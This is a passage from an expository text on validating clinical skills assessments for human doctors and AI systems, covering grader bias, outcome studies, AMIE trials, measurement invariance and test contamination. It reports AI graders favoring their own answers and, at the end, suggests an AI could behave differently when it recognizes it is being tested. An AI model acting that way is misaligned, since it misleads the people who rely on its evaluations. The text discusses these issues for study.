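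*MedCaseAgent* (2026) measures chance-corrected agreement on a related task, grading case reports written by AI. The AI grader and the clinicians had a weighted kappa of 0.76 for clinical coherence, with partial credit for near misses. The test covered only ten hospital cases, and a written report is easier to grade than a conversation in which the order of events matters.

A more serious problem is that AI graders favor their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. To separate favoritism from quality, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. If a model ranked its own answer second and the others ranked it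 fourth on average, the bias is two places.

All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Telling them who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, so hiding the names does not prevent it. In 200 consultations based on MedSP1000 cases, the bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Ansari and colleagues graded these consultations on five general criteria of their own. The original rubric items are much more specific and might leave less room for favoritism.

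Marking each checklist item separately would probably not remove a model's favoritism toward its own answers. Pombal and colleagues studied graders that mark each item as met or missed, including on programming tasks, where software can verify the answer. Among items that an answer had definitely failed, some models were more than 50% more likely to give credit wrongly when the answer was their own. On HealthBench, which lacks verified answers, they compared each model's marks with the majority vote of five reference graders. Favoritism shifted scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about four. The favoritism was worse for communication and emergency referrals than for accuracy.

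DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded MedSP1000 and also came third in it, with 56.6%. If it overrated its own answers by four points, as GPT-5 did on HealthBench, its corrected score would be 52.6%, which would put it fourth, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Familiar style may be part of the explanation, but a model also brings its own factual errors to the grading. If it has learned the wrong dose of a drug, it will put that dose in its answer and then mark it as correct, even when instructed to be impartial.

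AI graders can also favor length. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some long medical answers kept their high scores after the researchers attached them to unrelated questions. This could matter when an AI grader compares AI systems with doctors, who usually write less. In the pilot for the AMIE video trial, an AI grader scored doctors higher when they spoke than when they typed. People tend to say more than they type, so a preference for length could explain some of the difference, although the case checklists should have limited that effect.

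### Training the grader and marking twice

Medical schools' two traditional remedies for unreliable examiners are to train them and to use more than one. Schott and colleagues note that training improved reliability in some studies and made little difference in others.

For an AI grader, the nearest equivalent is better written instructions. Geathers and colleagues found that adding worked examples did not improve on plain instructions. It seems more promising to settle borderline decisions in advance, such as whether a doctor gets credit for something the patient volunteers. A team could have clinicians mark a sample of consultations, revise the instructions wherever the AI's marks differ from the clinicians', and then measure kappa for each item on a fresh sample. The fresh sample matters because instructions tuned to 50 transcripts may fit only those 50.

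The evidence for double marking is better. In Yokose and colleagues' study, two physicians scored each student separately and then discussed any differences. Shakur and colleagues tried something similar with models. GPT-4 alone differed from the human mark on 5.3% of transcripts. GPT-4 and three other models all gave the same mark on 86% of transcripts, and that mark differed from the human one on only 1.9% of those. If the human marks are correct, a school that accepted the shared marks and had a person mark the remaining transcripts would have a wrong mark on about 1.6% of all transcripts. This would remove more than two thirds of GPT-4's errors, and people would need to read only one transcript in seven.

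When the candidates are AI models, the graders should also come from different companies. Ansari and colleagues recommend mixed panels, and Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five model families reduced favoritism but did not eliminate it. A simpler precaution is to keep a model from grading itself or models from the same family, as the organizers of the Mexican OSCE kept examiners away from students they knew. Neither measure corrects a preference that all the graders share. If five models all give long answers higher scores, their grades will agree closely, so clinicians still need to check some of the transcripts on which the panel is unanimous.

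Pombal and colleagues also suggest using disagreement between graders to flag the items most open to favoritism. A test's designers could then rewrite those items or send them to clinicians. Deleting them would be easier and would improve every agreement statistic, but many would be about communication and when to send someone to the emergency room. Without them, the test would share the old bias of OSCE checklists toward whatever is easy to mark.

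## Do high scores predict good care?

Maya's school can learn from a reliable OSCE score how well she does in exams, but it still has to find out whether she treats real patients equally well.

### Kane's four steps

The testing specialist Michael Kane treats any use of a test score as an argument in which each step needs its own evidence. He sets out the theory in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), and *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) applies it to simulated exams in medicine. The table shows the four steps for Maya's consultation with Mr. Hall.

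| Step | What the school assumes | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| From performance to score (*scoring*) | Her 60% reflects how well she handled Mr. Hall | The checklist has no item for the pain that woke him |
| From score to expected score on similar tasks (*generalization*) | She would score about the same with other cases and examiners | She knows more about chest pain than about headaches |
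| From expected score to real practice (*extrapolation*) | She would do about as well with patients on a ward | She asks fewer questions when she is tired and nobody is watching |
| From real practice to a decision (*implications*) | She should see patients with less supervision | She interviews well but may not choose drugs safely |

A good result at one step does not make up for a bad one at another, so a test can measure something real and still lead to bad decisions. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient.

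The third step is usually the hardest to check. A school can check the first by asking a second examiner to watch the recording, and the second by adding stations. To check the third, it has to follow its graduates into practice, where they see different patients and work with different colleagues. It normally cannot observe the candidates it failed, because they never get to practice, so it has to look for any link between scores and care among those who passed.

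### The same case, unannounced

*Linking assessment to real life practice* (Lim, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023) tested the third step about as directly as possible. Pharmacy students in Melbourne took an OSCE in which a customer at one station asked for advice or a product. Four to six months later, trained actors visited the students as customers during their placements in real pharmacies. Each actor played the case the student had seen in the OSCE and scored the student on the same form. The students had agreed to a visit but did not know when it would happen or who the actor would be.

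The median score of the 92 students fell from 80.9% in the OSCE to 41.7% in the pharmacy. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.09, which could easily be chance. Even students who scored at least 90% in the OSCE had a median of 50% in the pharmacy. Students did especially badly at gathering information, the skill that a consultation is supposed to test better than a written exam does.

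The low correlation is weaker evidence against the OSCE than it seems, because each student had only one station and one customer, and a score from a single case depends heavily on chance. Chance doesn't explain why the average fell by half, though. Some of the drop may be due to forgetting, since the students had presumably studied for the OSCE but not for a surprise visit. The actors also noticed students avoiding certain topics, and suspected that they knew what to ask but were too embarrassed to ask it. If so, the OSCE measured whether students could ask these questions, but didn't detect the embarrassment that kept them from asking a customer.

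### Exam scores, milestone ratings and deaths

A larger study, *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024), compared assessments of doctors with their patients' outcomes. It followed 6,898 hospitalists (doctors who specialize in treating hospitalized patients) who had finished training between 2016 and 2018. They cared for older patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program, during 455,120 hospitalizations. The board exam in the table is the written test internists take after residency.

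| Outcome | Top quarter on the board exam, compared with the bottom quarter | High overall milestone rating, compared with a low one |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 8.0% lower | No significant difference |
| Readmission within 7 days | 9.3% lower | No significant difference |
| Death within 30 days | 3.5% lower | No significant difference |
| Readmission within 30 days | No significant difference | No significant difference |
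| Length of stay | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Consultations with specialists | 2.4% more | No significant difference |

About 3.5% of the patients died within seven days, so an 8% reduction means about one fewer death in every 360 hospitalizations. Gray and colleagues compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients, so high scorers getting jobs at better hospitals doesn't fully explain the result. It still doesn't prove that knowledge saved the patients, because doctors who study hard for an exam may also be more careful at work.

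High overall milestone ratings were associated with an estimated 2.7% increase in seven-day deaths, with a margin of error from a 5.2% reduction to a 10.6% increase. High ratings could therefore be associated with slightly fewer deaths, but probably not with a reduction as large as the one associated with high exam scores. The medical knowledge rating, which is supposed to cover much the same ground as the exam, predicted deaths no better than the overall rating.

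One likely reason is that every doctor takes the same exam, while each residency program has its own committee, which may be unusually strict or may round up the ratings of residents about to graduate. These problems affect the first two of Kane's steps, so the ratings may have failed to predict deaths because they were too noisy to predict anything very well.

Gray and several coauthors work for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which sets the exam. ABIM's announcement, *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), describes "a straight line" from good exam results to good patient outcomes, which is too strong for an observational study. *JAMA*, which published the study, also published letters about it from Brateanu, Auron and colleagues (2024) under the title *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Ratings and Certification Examination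 Scores*, and Gray and Landon replied.

The result is evidence against the view that written exams are a poor way to judge doctors. But every doctor in the study had spent years seeing patients under supervision, and a residency program had judged each of them ready to graduate. Among people who can already run a consultation, knowledge may account for much of the difference between better and worse doctors. The result therefore gives little reason to expect a written exam to work as well for a candidate who has never run a consultation.

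### Milestones and patients' opinions

The Milestones look more useful for predicting how patients feel about their doctor. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) studied 9,340 physicians. Those rated below the graduation target for professionalism and communication in their last year of training were significantly more likely to receive patient complaints in their first year of practice.

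A 2025 study in *JAMA* had a similar result for internists, family doctors, and obstetrician-gynecologists. According to ACGME's *Study Links Higher Milestones Ratings to Better Patient Experience* (2025), doctors with higher ratings in the same two competencies got better reviews on a standard patient survey in their first year of independent practice. The ACGME says more research is needed to connect the ratings to clinical outcomes.

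ACGME staff helped write both of these studies, and ABIM staff helped write the one that favored ABIM's exam, so each organization has helped produce the evidence that its own assessment works. The findings are still compatible, because a doctor can be kind and clear but choose the wrong antibiotic. A supervisor who has watched a resident talk to patients for three years is better placed to predict patient complaints than patient deaths.

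There is also weak evidence that the Milestones predict exam results. In *Can ACGME Milestones predict surgical specialty board passage*, Ottum, Chao and colleagues (2021) found that residents with higher average ratings were more likely to pass the written board exam in obstetrics and gynecology. The study covered 45 residents at one program in Detroit, nine of whom failed. The best predictors were the ratings for practice-based learning and systems-based practice, but with so few failures, their order could easily be due to chance. Ottum and colleagues also chose and tested their cutoffs on the same residents.

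### What OSCE scores predict

The best evidence on OSCEs comes from Canada, where from the early 1990s doctors had to pass a 20-case OSCE to get a license. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took the exam between 1993 and 1996 and then worked in Ontario or Quebec. The researchers counted complaints that medical regulators upheld after investigating, and by 2005, 17.1% of the doctors had at least one.

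The study also included 52 doctors who never passed the OSCE but got a license while the new rules were coming in, so it partly avoided the usual problem of observing only people who passed.

The table shows how the rate of upheld complaints changed when a score was two standard deviations lower, which is about the gap between candidates at the 84th and 16th percentiles.

| Score | All complaints | Complaints about quality of care |
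|---|---|---|
| OSCE: communication | 38% more | 38% more |
| OSCE: data gathering | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| OSCE: problem solving | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Written exam: multiple choice | 25% more | No significant difference |
| Written exam: clinical decision making | 51% more | 77% more |

The communication score was the only part of the OSCE that predicted complaints, although it was the least reliable part. It came from only three or four cases and had an average alpha of 0.41, compared with 0.66 for data gathering. Noise in a score usually weakens its measured relationship with other variables, so a more reliable communication score would probably have predicted complaints better.

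The prediction was too weak to be much use in judging any one doctor. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, or about one every 23 years, and those in the top quarter had 2.51, or about one every 40 years.

Complaints measure a doctor's manners better than medical skill, since a patient can tell that a doctor was rude but may never learn that the doctor forgot an important question. This could be part of the reason data-gathering scores didn't predict complaints. It can't be the whole reason, because the written test of decision making predicted complaints better than the communication score did. That test covered only the steps in a case where a mistake could harm the patient. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest choosing OSCE items the same way.

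Their suggestion is relevant to automated evaluations of AI, many of which give a large share of their marks for asking questions and ordering tests. The Canadian data-gathering score also came from case-specific checklists, and it was unrelated to complaints.

In a follow-up, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2009), in *The Quebec-Ontario Follow-up Study*, looked at the care that some of the same doctors gave in Quebec. When a doctor's communication score was two standard deviations higher:

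- Women aged 50 to 69 were 28% more likely to have a screening mammogram.
- Patients who had stayed on a new blood pressure drug for two months were 20% less likely to stop it in the next four.

Both results make sense because a patient has to agree to a mammogram and keep taking pills that may not make her feel any better. Doctors with higher problem-solving scores were also less likely to give an unnecessarily advanced antibiotic for a bacterial infection.

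Other results were harder to explain. Male doctors with higher OSCE scores were more likely to prescribe antibiotics for viral infections, which antibiotics can't treat, while female doctors with higher scores were less likely to. Neither exam predicted whether doctors chose cost-effective blood pressure drugs. With so many scores and outcomes, a few associations will appear by chance, so the communication score's repeated success in predicting care is more convincing than any single result. The Medical Council of Canada, which runs both exams, helped pay for the research, but the researchers published the disappointing findings along with the good ones.

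### After the US dropped its licensing OSCE

The United States had a similar exam, Step 2 Clinical Skills, until 2021. If the exam had kept weak doctors out of residency, residents who started without it should have been worse.

*Validating ECFMG Certification Policy Changes Using ACGME Milestones* studied 13,621 doctors who trained abroad and started US internal medicine residencies between 2021 and 2023. These doctors need a certificate from the Educational Commission for Foreign Medical Graduates (ECFMG) to enter a US residency. Passing Step 2 Clinical Skills was one of the requirements until the exam ended and the commission introduced a different clinical skills requirement. Some of the doctors were certified under the old rules and some under the new ones. After six months, the two groups' ratings for patient care and communication did not differ significantly.

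Residents who had failed the exam at some point did get lower ratings than the others, but the differences were tiny. On a five-level scale, they were 0.10 points for patient care and 0.08 for communication.

The study suggests that the commission could replace the exam without much harm, but not that it could have dropped the requirement altogether. The outcome measure is also weak, because the only evidence about the residents' work was their milestone ratings, and Gray and colleagues found no link between those ratings and patients' deaths. The study also compared each resident with the average for her program. This accounts for some programs rating more strictly, but if a program took in more weak residents, its average would fall and the comparison would miss part of the decline.

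### AMIE with real patients

Google's trials of AMIE with actors also left the third step open. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a first attempt at that step, which Google ran with a Boston hospital in 2025. One hundred patients with urgent appointments at a primary care clinic chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and suggested diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

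A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it for reasons such as danger or distress to the patient, but no physician had to. Physicians added something three times, once to correct AMIE, which had told a patient that a past operation was in the future. One hundred conversations are too few to rule out rare dangers. A system that needed stopping in one of every 40 conversations on average would still have about an 8% chance of getting through 100 without being stopped.

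Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE had listed it among its suggestions in 90% of the 98 cases with complete data, in its top three in 75%, and first in 56%. Real patients are probably harder to diagnose than actors. The writer of an actor's case chooses the diagnosis first and then supplies the clues, while a real patient's diagnosis may depend on a test nobody has done yet.

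Physicians also rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans against those of the doctors who saw the patients, without being told which were which. The ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the doctors' plans were rated significantly more practical and cost-effective. AMIE did not have the large lead over doctors that it had in the trials with actors.

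The comparison is unfair in both directions. Only the doctors could examine the patients. On the other hand, they had AMIE's suggestions, though 16 of the 60 who returned a survey had not had a chance to read them. Those suggestions could also affect the 90% figure. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the record mostly reflected a clinician's opinion, which AMIE might have influenced. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in those cases, though they may also have been easier.

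The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, mental health problems, and anyone with more than one main complaint or without a computer. The participants were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. Even so, two people had to drop out during the chat because, unlike actors following a script, they wanted help with something other than the reason on their record. One concern involved pregnancy and the other mental health.

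The feasibility study shows that AMIE can take a useful history from cooperative patients under close supervision. It cannot show whether AMIE improved care, because it had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without talking to AMIE first.

### Chatbots and the public

Most people who consult a chatbot about their health do so without a doctor's supervision. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well this works with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. They decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which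 for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the three models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly worse than people without a chatbot. The models alone were right about what to do next in 56.3% of cases, and their users were right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as people without a chatbot.

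The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with users, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and in nine of those the user never supplied more. Users then named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 percentage points less often than the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were relevant, so users had to pick out the good suggestions themselves.

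The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The university's announcement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), blames the models' inaccurate and inconsistent information. This is fair but incomplete, because much of the loss came from good information that never got from the user to the model or from the model to the user.

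Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted these failures. They found 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions. The models usually passed, but in several cases they scored above 80% on the questions while the success rate among users was below 20%. Across the scenarios, question scores and user success rates were largely unrelated.

They also replaced the participants with language models that played the user. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another for choosing what to do next, people scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. Simulated users also varied much less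 than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they either all chose the right course of action or all chose the wrong one.

This is the strongest evidence so far against relying on AI patients alone. Tests such as MedSP1000 may miss even more, because they grade what the doctor says and does, not what the patient takes away. A model can earn the point for mentioning a dangerous condition even if a real patient would ignore the warning.

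Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and all three models are now obsolete, so the exact scores are out of date. Newer models may well produce better questions and clearer advice. The participants were also not ill. Someone with a real headache can answer questions that the scenario does not cover and has more reason to pay attention, but may also be frightened or in too much pain to type. Still, better models will not necessarily fix the problem, because the models in this study could already name a relevant condition in nearly every case.

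AMIE's patients in Boston may have done better partly because AMIE led the conversation. It asked questions and then summarized the history so that the patient could correct it, whereas Bean's participants had to decide what to mention. However, Brodeur and colleagues scored AMIE's list of diagnoses, while Bean and colleagues scored what people concluded after the chat. The two studies would be much easier to compare if the Boston patients had also been asked to name their likely condition and decide how urgently they needed care.

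## Does the same score mean the same thing for an AI and a doctor?

Suppose Maya and an AI system both score 80% on the same OSCE. Her school can interpret her score using fifty years of research on students like her. The AI's score means the same thing only if the exam works the same way for both of them.

### Measurement invariance

A test has *measurement invariance* between two groups if it measures the same thing in the same way in both. Two candidates with equal ability then have the same chance of any given score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this a necessary condition for comparing scores between populations. They explain it with a standard formula for the score on one item:

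item score = baseline + loading × ability + noise

The *loading* is how much the item score rises with ability. Suppose ability runs from 0 to 100, and a student's chance of asking Mr. Hall about his medicines is 10% plus 0.8 percentage points for each point of ability. A student with an ability of 50 asks half the time, and one with an ability of 90 asks 82% of the time, so a tick for this item is some evidence of skill. Suppose a developer has instructed an AI to ask every patient about medicines. The AI gets the tick every time, however good it is at medicine. Its baseline (100%) and loading (0) both differ from the students', so the item is not invariant.

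Invariance can fail between people too. Natesan and colleagues checked whether supervisors in Beirut used the ACGME competencies in the same way. Only six had rated enough residents for the analysis. Two of them had matching loadings, but even their baselines differed, which suggests that one was stricter.

A high alpha doesn't establish invariance. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Dorner and colleagues in which three language models took a personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not fit the questionnaire's five traits, even where alpha was high.

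Sühr and colleagues compare giving human tests to AI with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a zero would not mean the robot was dead. They want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones for it. That seems too strong for OSCEs. If an AI tells Mr. Hall to go to the hospital today, he benefits whatever kind of ability produced the advice. Invariance isn't necessary if a score only records what a candidate did in certain cases. But schools use exams to predict how candidates will handle other cases, and research on students supports that prediction for an AI only if the exam works similarly for both.

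### Which questions are hard?

García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, looked for such differences in Spain's January 2026 exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They gave the questions to GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, in 12 configurations with different prompts and amounts of reasoning. For each of 828 questions, they compared the share of human candidates who answered correctly with the share of configurations that did.

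The humans averaged 62.5% and the AI averaged 93.2%. That gap is compatible with invariance, because one group can be better than the other. It is more useful to compare which questions were hard for each, and the correlation between question difficulty for the humans and for the AI was only 0.40.

Some of the shortfall was inevitable. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the questions correctly, which leaves no way to tell which of those the AI found harder. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated what would happen if humans and AI shared a single ability and the AI just had more of it. In their simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is:

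chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

For example, if the AI's ability were 3 units above the average human's, it would have a 95% chance of correctly answering a question that half of humans get right, and an 83% chance on one that 20% of humans get right. Every question gets easier, but the order of difficulty stays the same. Even with so many perfect scores, this model predicted a correlation of 0.63, and none of 2,000 simulations produced one as low as 0.40. It also predicted that there would be about 51 questions that most humans would miss and every configuration would get right, but there were actually 147.

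So the AI did not behave like a human candidate who had studied harder. This was not a formal test of invariance, which would have required each person's answers instead of totals. A more complicated model that assumes a single ability might still fit the data. The AI's training data may also have included similar questions.

A larger German study makes that last explanation less convincing, because its questions are not public. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared students and models on about 6,500 questions without images and found correlations of 0.32 and 0.33 for the two exams. In the first exam, 128 questions were hard for students and 93 were hard for the best models, but only 12 were on both lists. About four would be expected on both by chance, so students and models find some of the same questions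 hard, but not many. *Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT* found no meaningful correlation on orthopedic questions.

Humans and AI were more alike in their mistakes. When the models in the Spanish study got a question wrong, they picked the most popular wrong answer among humans 64% of the time, about as often as people who got those questions wrong.

These were all multiple-choice tests, and no published study appears to have run the same analysis on consultations. The closest is the trial that compared Doctorina and other AI systems with doctors in Poland. Doctors diagnosed 64% of the simplest cases correctly and 37% of the most complex, while Doctorina's accuracy fell only from 84% to 80%. But the most complex group had only 15 cases, and Nkansah and colleagues could not rule out that complexity affected doctors and Doctorina equally. All five AI systems got the main diagnosis wrong in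 eight cases, and in seven of those, so did every doctor who saw the patient. If doctors and AI had found different cases hard, the doctors would more likely have all been wrong in only two or three of the eight. The hardest consultations may be hard for everyone, or the answer key may have been wrong in some of them. The trial had only one or two doctors per case, which is too few to tell.

### Does a good score imply the basics?

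An OSCE doesn't normally check whether a candidate can tell a left knee from a right one. Examiners assume so, and they are almost always right, because nobody gets through medical school without such basic skills. AMIE outscored the doctors in the video trial but overlooked a patient moving the wrong knee.

The German exams show how misleading this assumption can be. On the first exam, students averaged 71% on questions without images and 64% on questions with them, so their error rate rose by about a quarter. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99% without images and 83% with them, and its error rate rose more than twentyfold. A teacher would not expect a student who scored 99% on the text questions to have much trouble with the pictures. AMIE's perception was uneven too. In Nagda and colleagues' automated tests, it scored 88% on recognizing behavior that indicates pain but only 3% on nystagmus (flickering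 eyes), though people would also find nystagmus harder to see on a video call.

Similar unevenness appears outside medicine. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested a range of cognitive functions and found an average gap of 45 points between a model's best and worst scores, compared with 9 for groups of people. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because averaging over a group hides the unevenness of its members. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. Sorting the tasks into the usual human categories predicted the models' scores no better than sorting them at random.

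Doctors' skills are uneven too, which is why OSCEs need so many stations, and an AI's skills are at least partly related to one another. Hou and colleagues found that one general factor, closely tied to a model's size, accounted for much of the pattern in its scores. The Spanish exams are even more reassuring, because whenever at least 80% of humans answered a question correctly, at least half of the AI configurations did too. A leading model probably knows any basic fact that a written question can test.

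The remaining danger is that an AI will fail at basics that exams leave out because no human candidate would get them wrong. Running more cases doesn't help much if they all come from exams for humans. It would probably help more to collect the mistakes AI systems make, such as failing to notice that a knee is the wrong one, and write new stations that test for them.

### Does AI skill grow in the order of the Milestones?

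The Milestones assume that a resident at Level 4 has already mastered the lower levels. Evidence that skills develop in this order is limited even for residents and almost nonexistent for AI.

The German study offers a hint that the order may differ. Cirkel and colleagues had five AI models describe samples of the questions that were hard only for students or only for models. On the second exam, the questions hard only for students tended to require recall of a specific test, disease or standard treatment. Those hard only for models tended to involve choosing the appropriate next step in a realistic situation, sometimes with a legal or ethical side. A resident usually learns her hospital's routines long before she can recall rare diseases, so a model could be advanced at recall but a beginner at routine decisions. This is weak evidence, because no person checked the descriptions. The researchers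 also didn't tell the models that the questions came from German exams, so the models may have applied another country's rules.

Greater ability does not necessarily make a model more like a person, either. In one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, the candidate reads a sequence of items and reports when one matches the item a fixed number of steps back. Both people and models sometimes mistake an item that matches at the wrong distance for a correct match, but the models also raised far more false alarms than people did over items without this misleading match. Larger models did better overall, but their errors did not consistently become more humanlike.

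The order in which an AI acquired its skills doesn't matter as long as it has them all now. Testing each level separately would check this, and would be fairly cheap with AI patients. The Milestones would then work as a list of skills to check, but assigning the AI a single level would no longer make sense. If a model did 95% of what Level 4 describes and 60% of what Level 2 describes, its developers should report both percentages.

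### Thoroughness or judgement?

Maya has eight minutes with Mr. Hall, so the questions she chooses reveal something about her judgement. Experienced doctors sometimes lose checklist marks because they skip questions they consider unnecessary. An AI has no other patients waiting, so it can ask all ten checklist questions and twenty more.

MedSP1000 has no general penalty for unnecessary tests, and Liang and colleagues set no maximum number of turns, so thoroughness may have raised some of the scores.

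Thoroughness doesn't fully explain AMIE's higher scores. In the AMIE video trial, AMIE's consultations averaged 8.9 minutes and the doctors' averaged 9.3, so AMIE didn't score higher by taking more time. It may still have fitted in more questions and examinations, some of which were probably unnecessary.

An exam also shouldn't penalize an AI for lacking a doctor's shortcuts. Doctors skip questions partly because they are short of time. If asking about medicines takes ten seconds, an AI that always asks is more useful than a doctor who is usually right about when to skip the question. But the patient has to answer the questions and undergo the tests, so an exam could limit their number or subtract marks for unnecessary ones.

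A more serious problem is that a thorough candidate can earn most of the marks but miss the most important one. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models did well on low-stakes administrative and communication items but frequently left out critical ones, such as sending the patient to emergency care or warning against a dangerous treatment. A plain percentage hides this difference. If one AI doesn't ask Mr. Hall about smoking and another doesn't tell him to go to the hospital, and neither misses anything else, both score 90% on a ten-item checklist.

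*A rubric landscape* recommends capping the score when a candidate misses a safety-critical item. With a cap of 50%, the second AI would get 50% however many other questions it asked. The cap would be just as sensible for students, but it matters more for a candidate that can earn the easy marks with almost no effort.

### Is 60% a bad score?

Liang and colleagues conclude that current language models are "not yet reliable enough" for safe use in clinical practice, because GPT-5.5 scored 60.4% on MedSP1000 and the other models scored lower. The conclusion may be right, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Board-certified doctors scored 68% on their checklists in the AMIE video trial, and few people would conclude from that score that those doctors are unsafe to practice.

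The two numbers come from different tests, so they can't be used to judge whether the doctors did better than GPT-5.5, or by how much. The AMIE checklists allowed half points, for example, but MedSP1000 doesn't. Without doctors' scores on MedSP1000, nobody knows whether 60.4% is poor, normal or excellent. Some teaching checklists include everything an ideal student might do, and a good doctor could easily leave out a third of it.

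The score also depends on how researchers average the items. GPT-5.5's 60.4% counts every item equally. The score falls to 54.4% if each of the six ACGME competencies counts equally instead, mainly because the model's low score for practice-based learning then has more weight. On the 100 cases that clinicians checked, Liang and colleagues report 64.4% for GPT-5.5 in one analysis and 67.1% in another, probably also because the averaging differed.

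*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) makes a related point about written tests, where 70% on one set of questions can require much more ability than 70% on another. It recommends *item response theory*, a family of methods that estimate each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability together. The formula from the Spanish simulation is the simplest example. Under that formula, a candidate whose ability is one unit above the difficulty of every question would score 73%, but only 50% on a test one unit harder.

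This would make scores on different tests easier to compare, but it would still require invariance. The method normally assumes that an item is equally difficult for everyone with the same ability, and the Spanish and German results suggest that this assumption often fails when humans are compared with AI. Researchers could compare AI systems with each other using difficulties estimated from AI answers alone. To compare an AI with doctors, the simplest solution is still to have some doctors take the same test.

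An average score can hide how often treatment plans are poor, which is what a hospital most needs to know. In the trial with doctors in Poland, the doctors averaged 61 out of 100 for initial treatment, but their plans varied widely. Reviewers rated 31% of them excellent and 26% poor or very poor. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 67% and 5%. The share of poor plans is easier to interpret than the average because it is closer to how often a patient would get bad treatment.

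### Has the candidate seen the exam?

Medical schools try to keep their stations secret, since a student who sees the checklist beforehand can memorize it. MedSP1000's cases come from MedEdPORTAL, where anyone can download the patient's script and the scoring criteria. A language model may well have been trained on both.

Questions from written tests have almost certainly appeared in the text used to train AI models. Cirkel and colleagues cite research by Gallifant and colleagues, who searched a large public collection of training text for MedQA's test questions and found overlapping runs of words for 99% of the questions. The overlap doesn't prove that any particular model memorized the answers, and a short phrase can match by coincidence.

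The German exams provide some evidence that models can do well without having seen the questions. Three of the models had finished their main training between the spring and autumn exams of 2024. If they had relied on memory, they should have done noticeably worse in the autumn. Their scores on the second licensing exam fell by one to three points, but the score of GPT-5.4, whose training ended long after both exams, fell by almost four, so the autumn exam was probably just harder. Cirkel and colleagues point out that the models could still have been trained on study materials that paraphrased the questions.

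MedSP1000's low scores are also some evidence against memorization, because a model that had memorized the criteria should have met more than 60% of them. But exposure could have helped with some cases and not others, or helped one company's model more than another's. Researchers could test for this by changing important details, such as which drug a patient takes, and checking whether scores fall. If a model still treats the patient as in the original case, it has memorized the case without understanding it. Some familiarity is legitimate, since doctors also learn from published cases, but they have to apply what they learned to patients who differ from those cases.

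### Does the candidate know it is an exam?

People behave differently when they know someone is grading them. The pharmacy students in Melbourne scored about half as well with an unannounced customer as they had in their OSCE. An AI could show a similar difference if it recognizes a test, and most automated tests are easy to recognize. In MedSP1000, for example, the model must put its speech and clinical actions in separate fields and fill in a third to signal that a stage is complete, which it would not have to do when chatting with a real patient.

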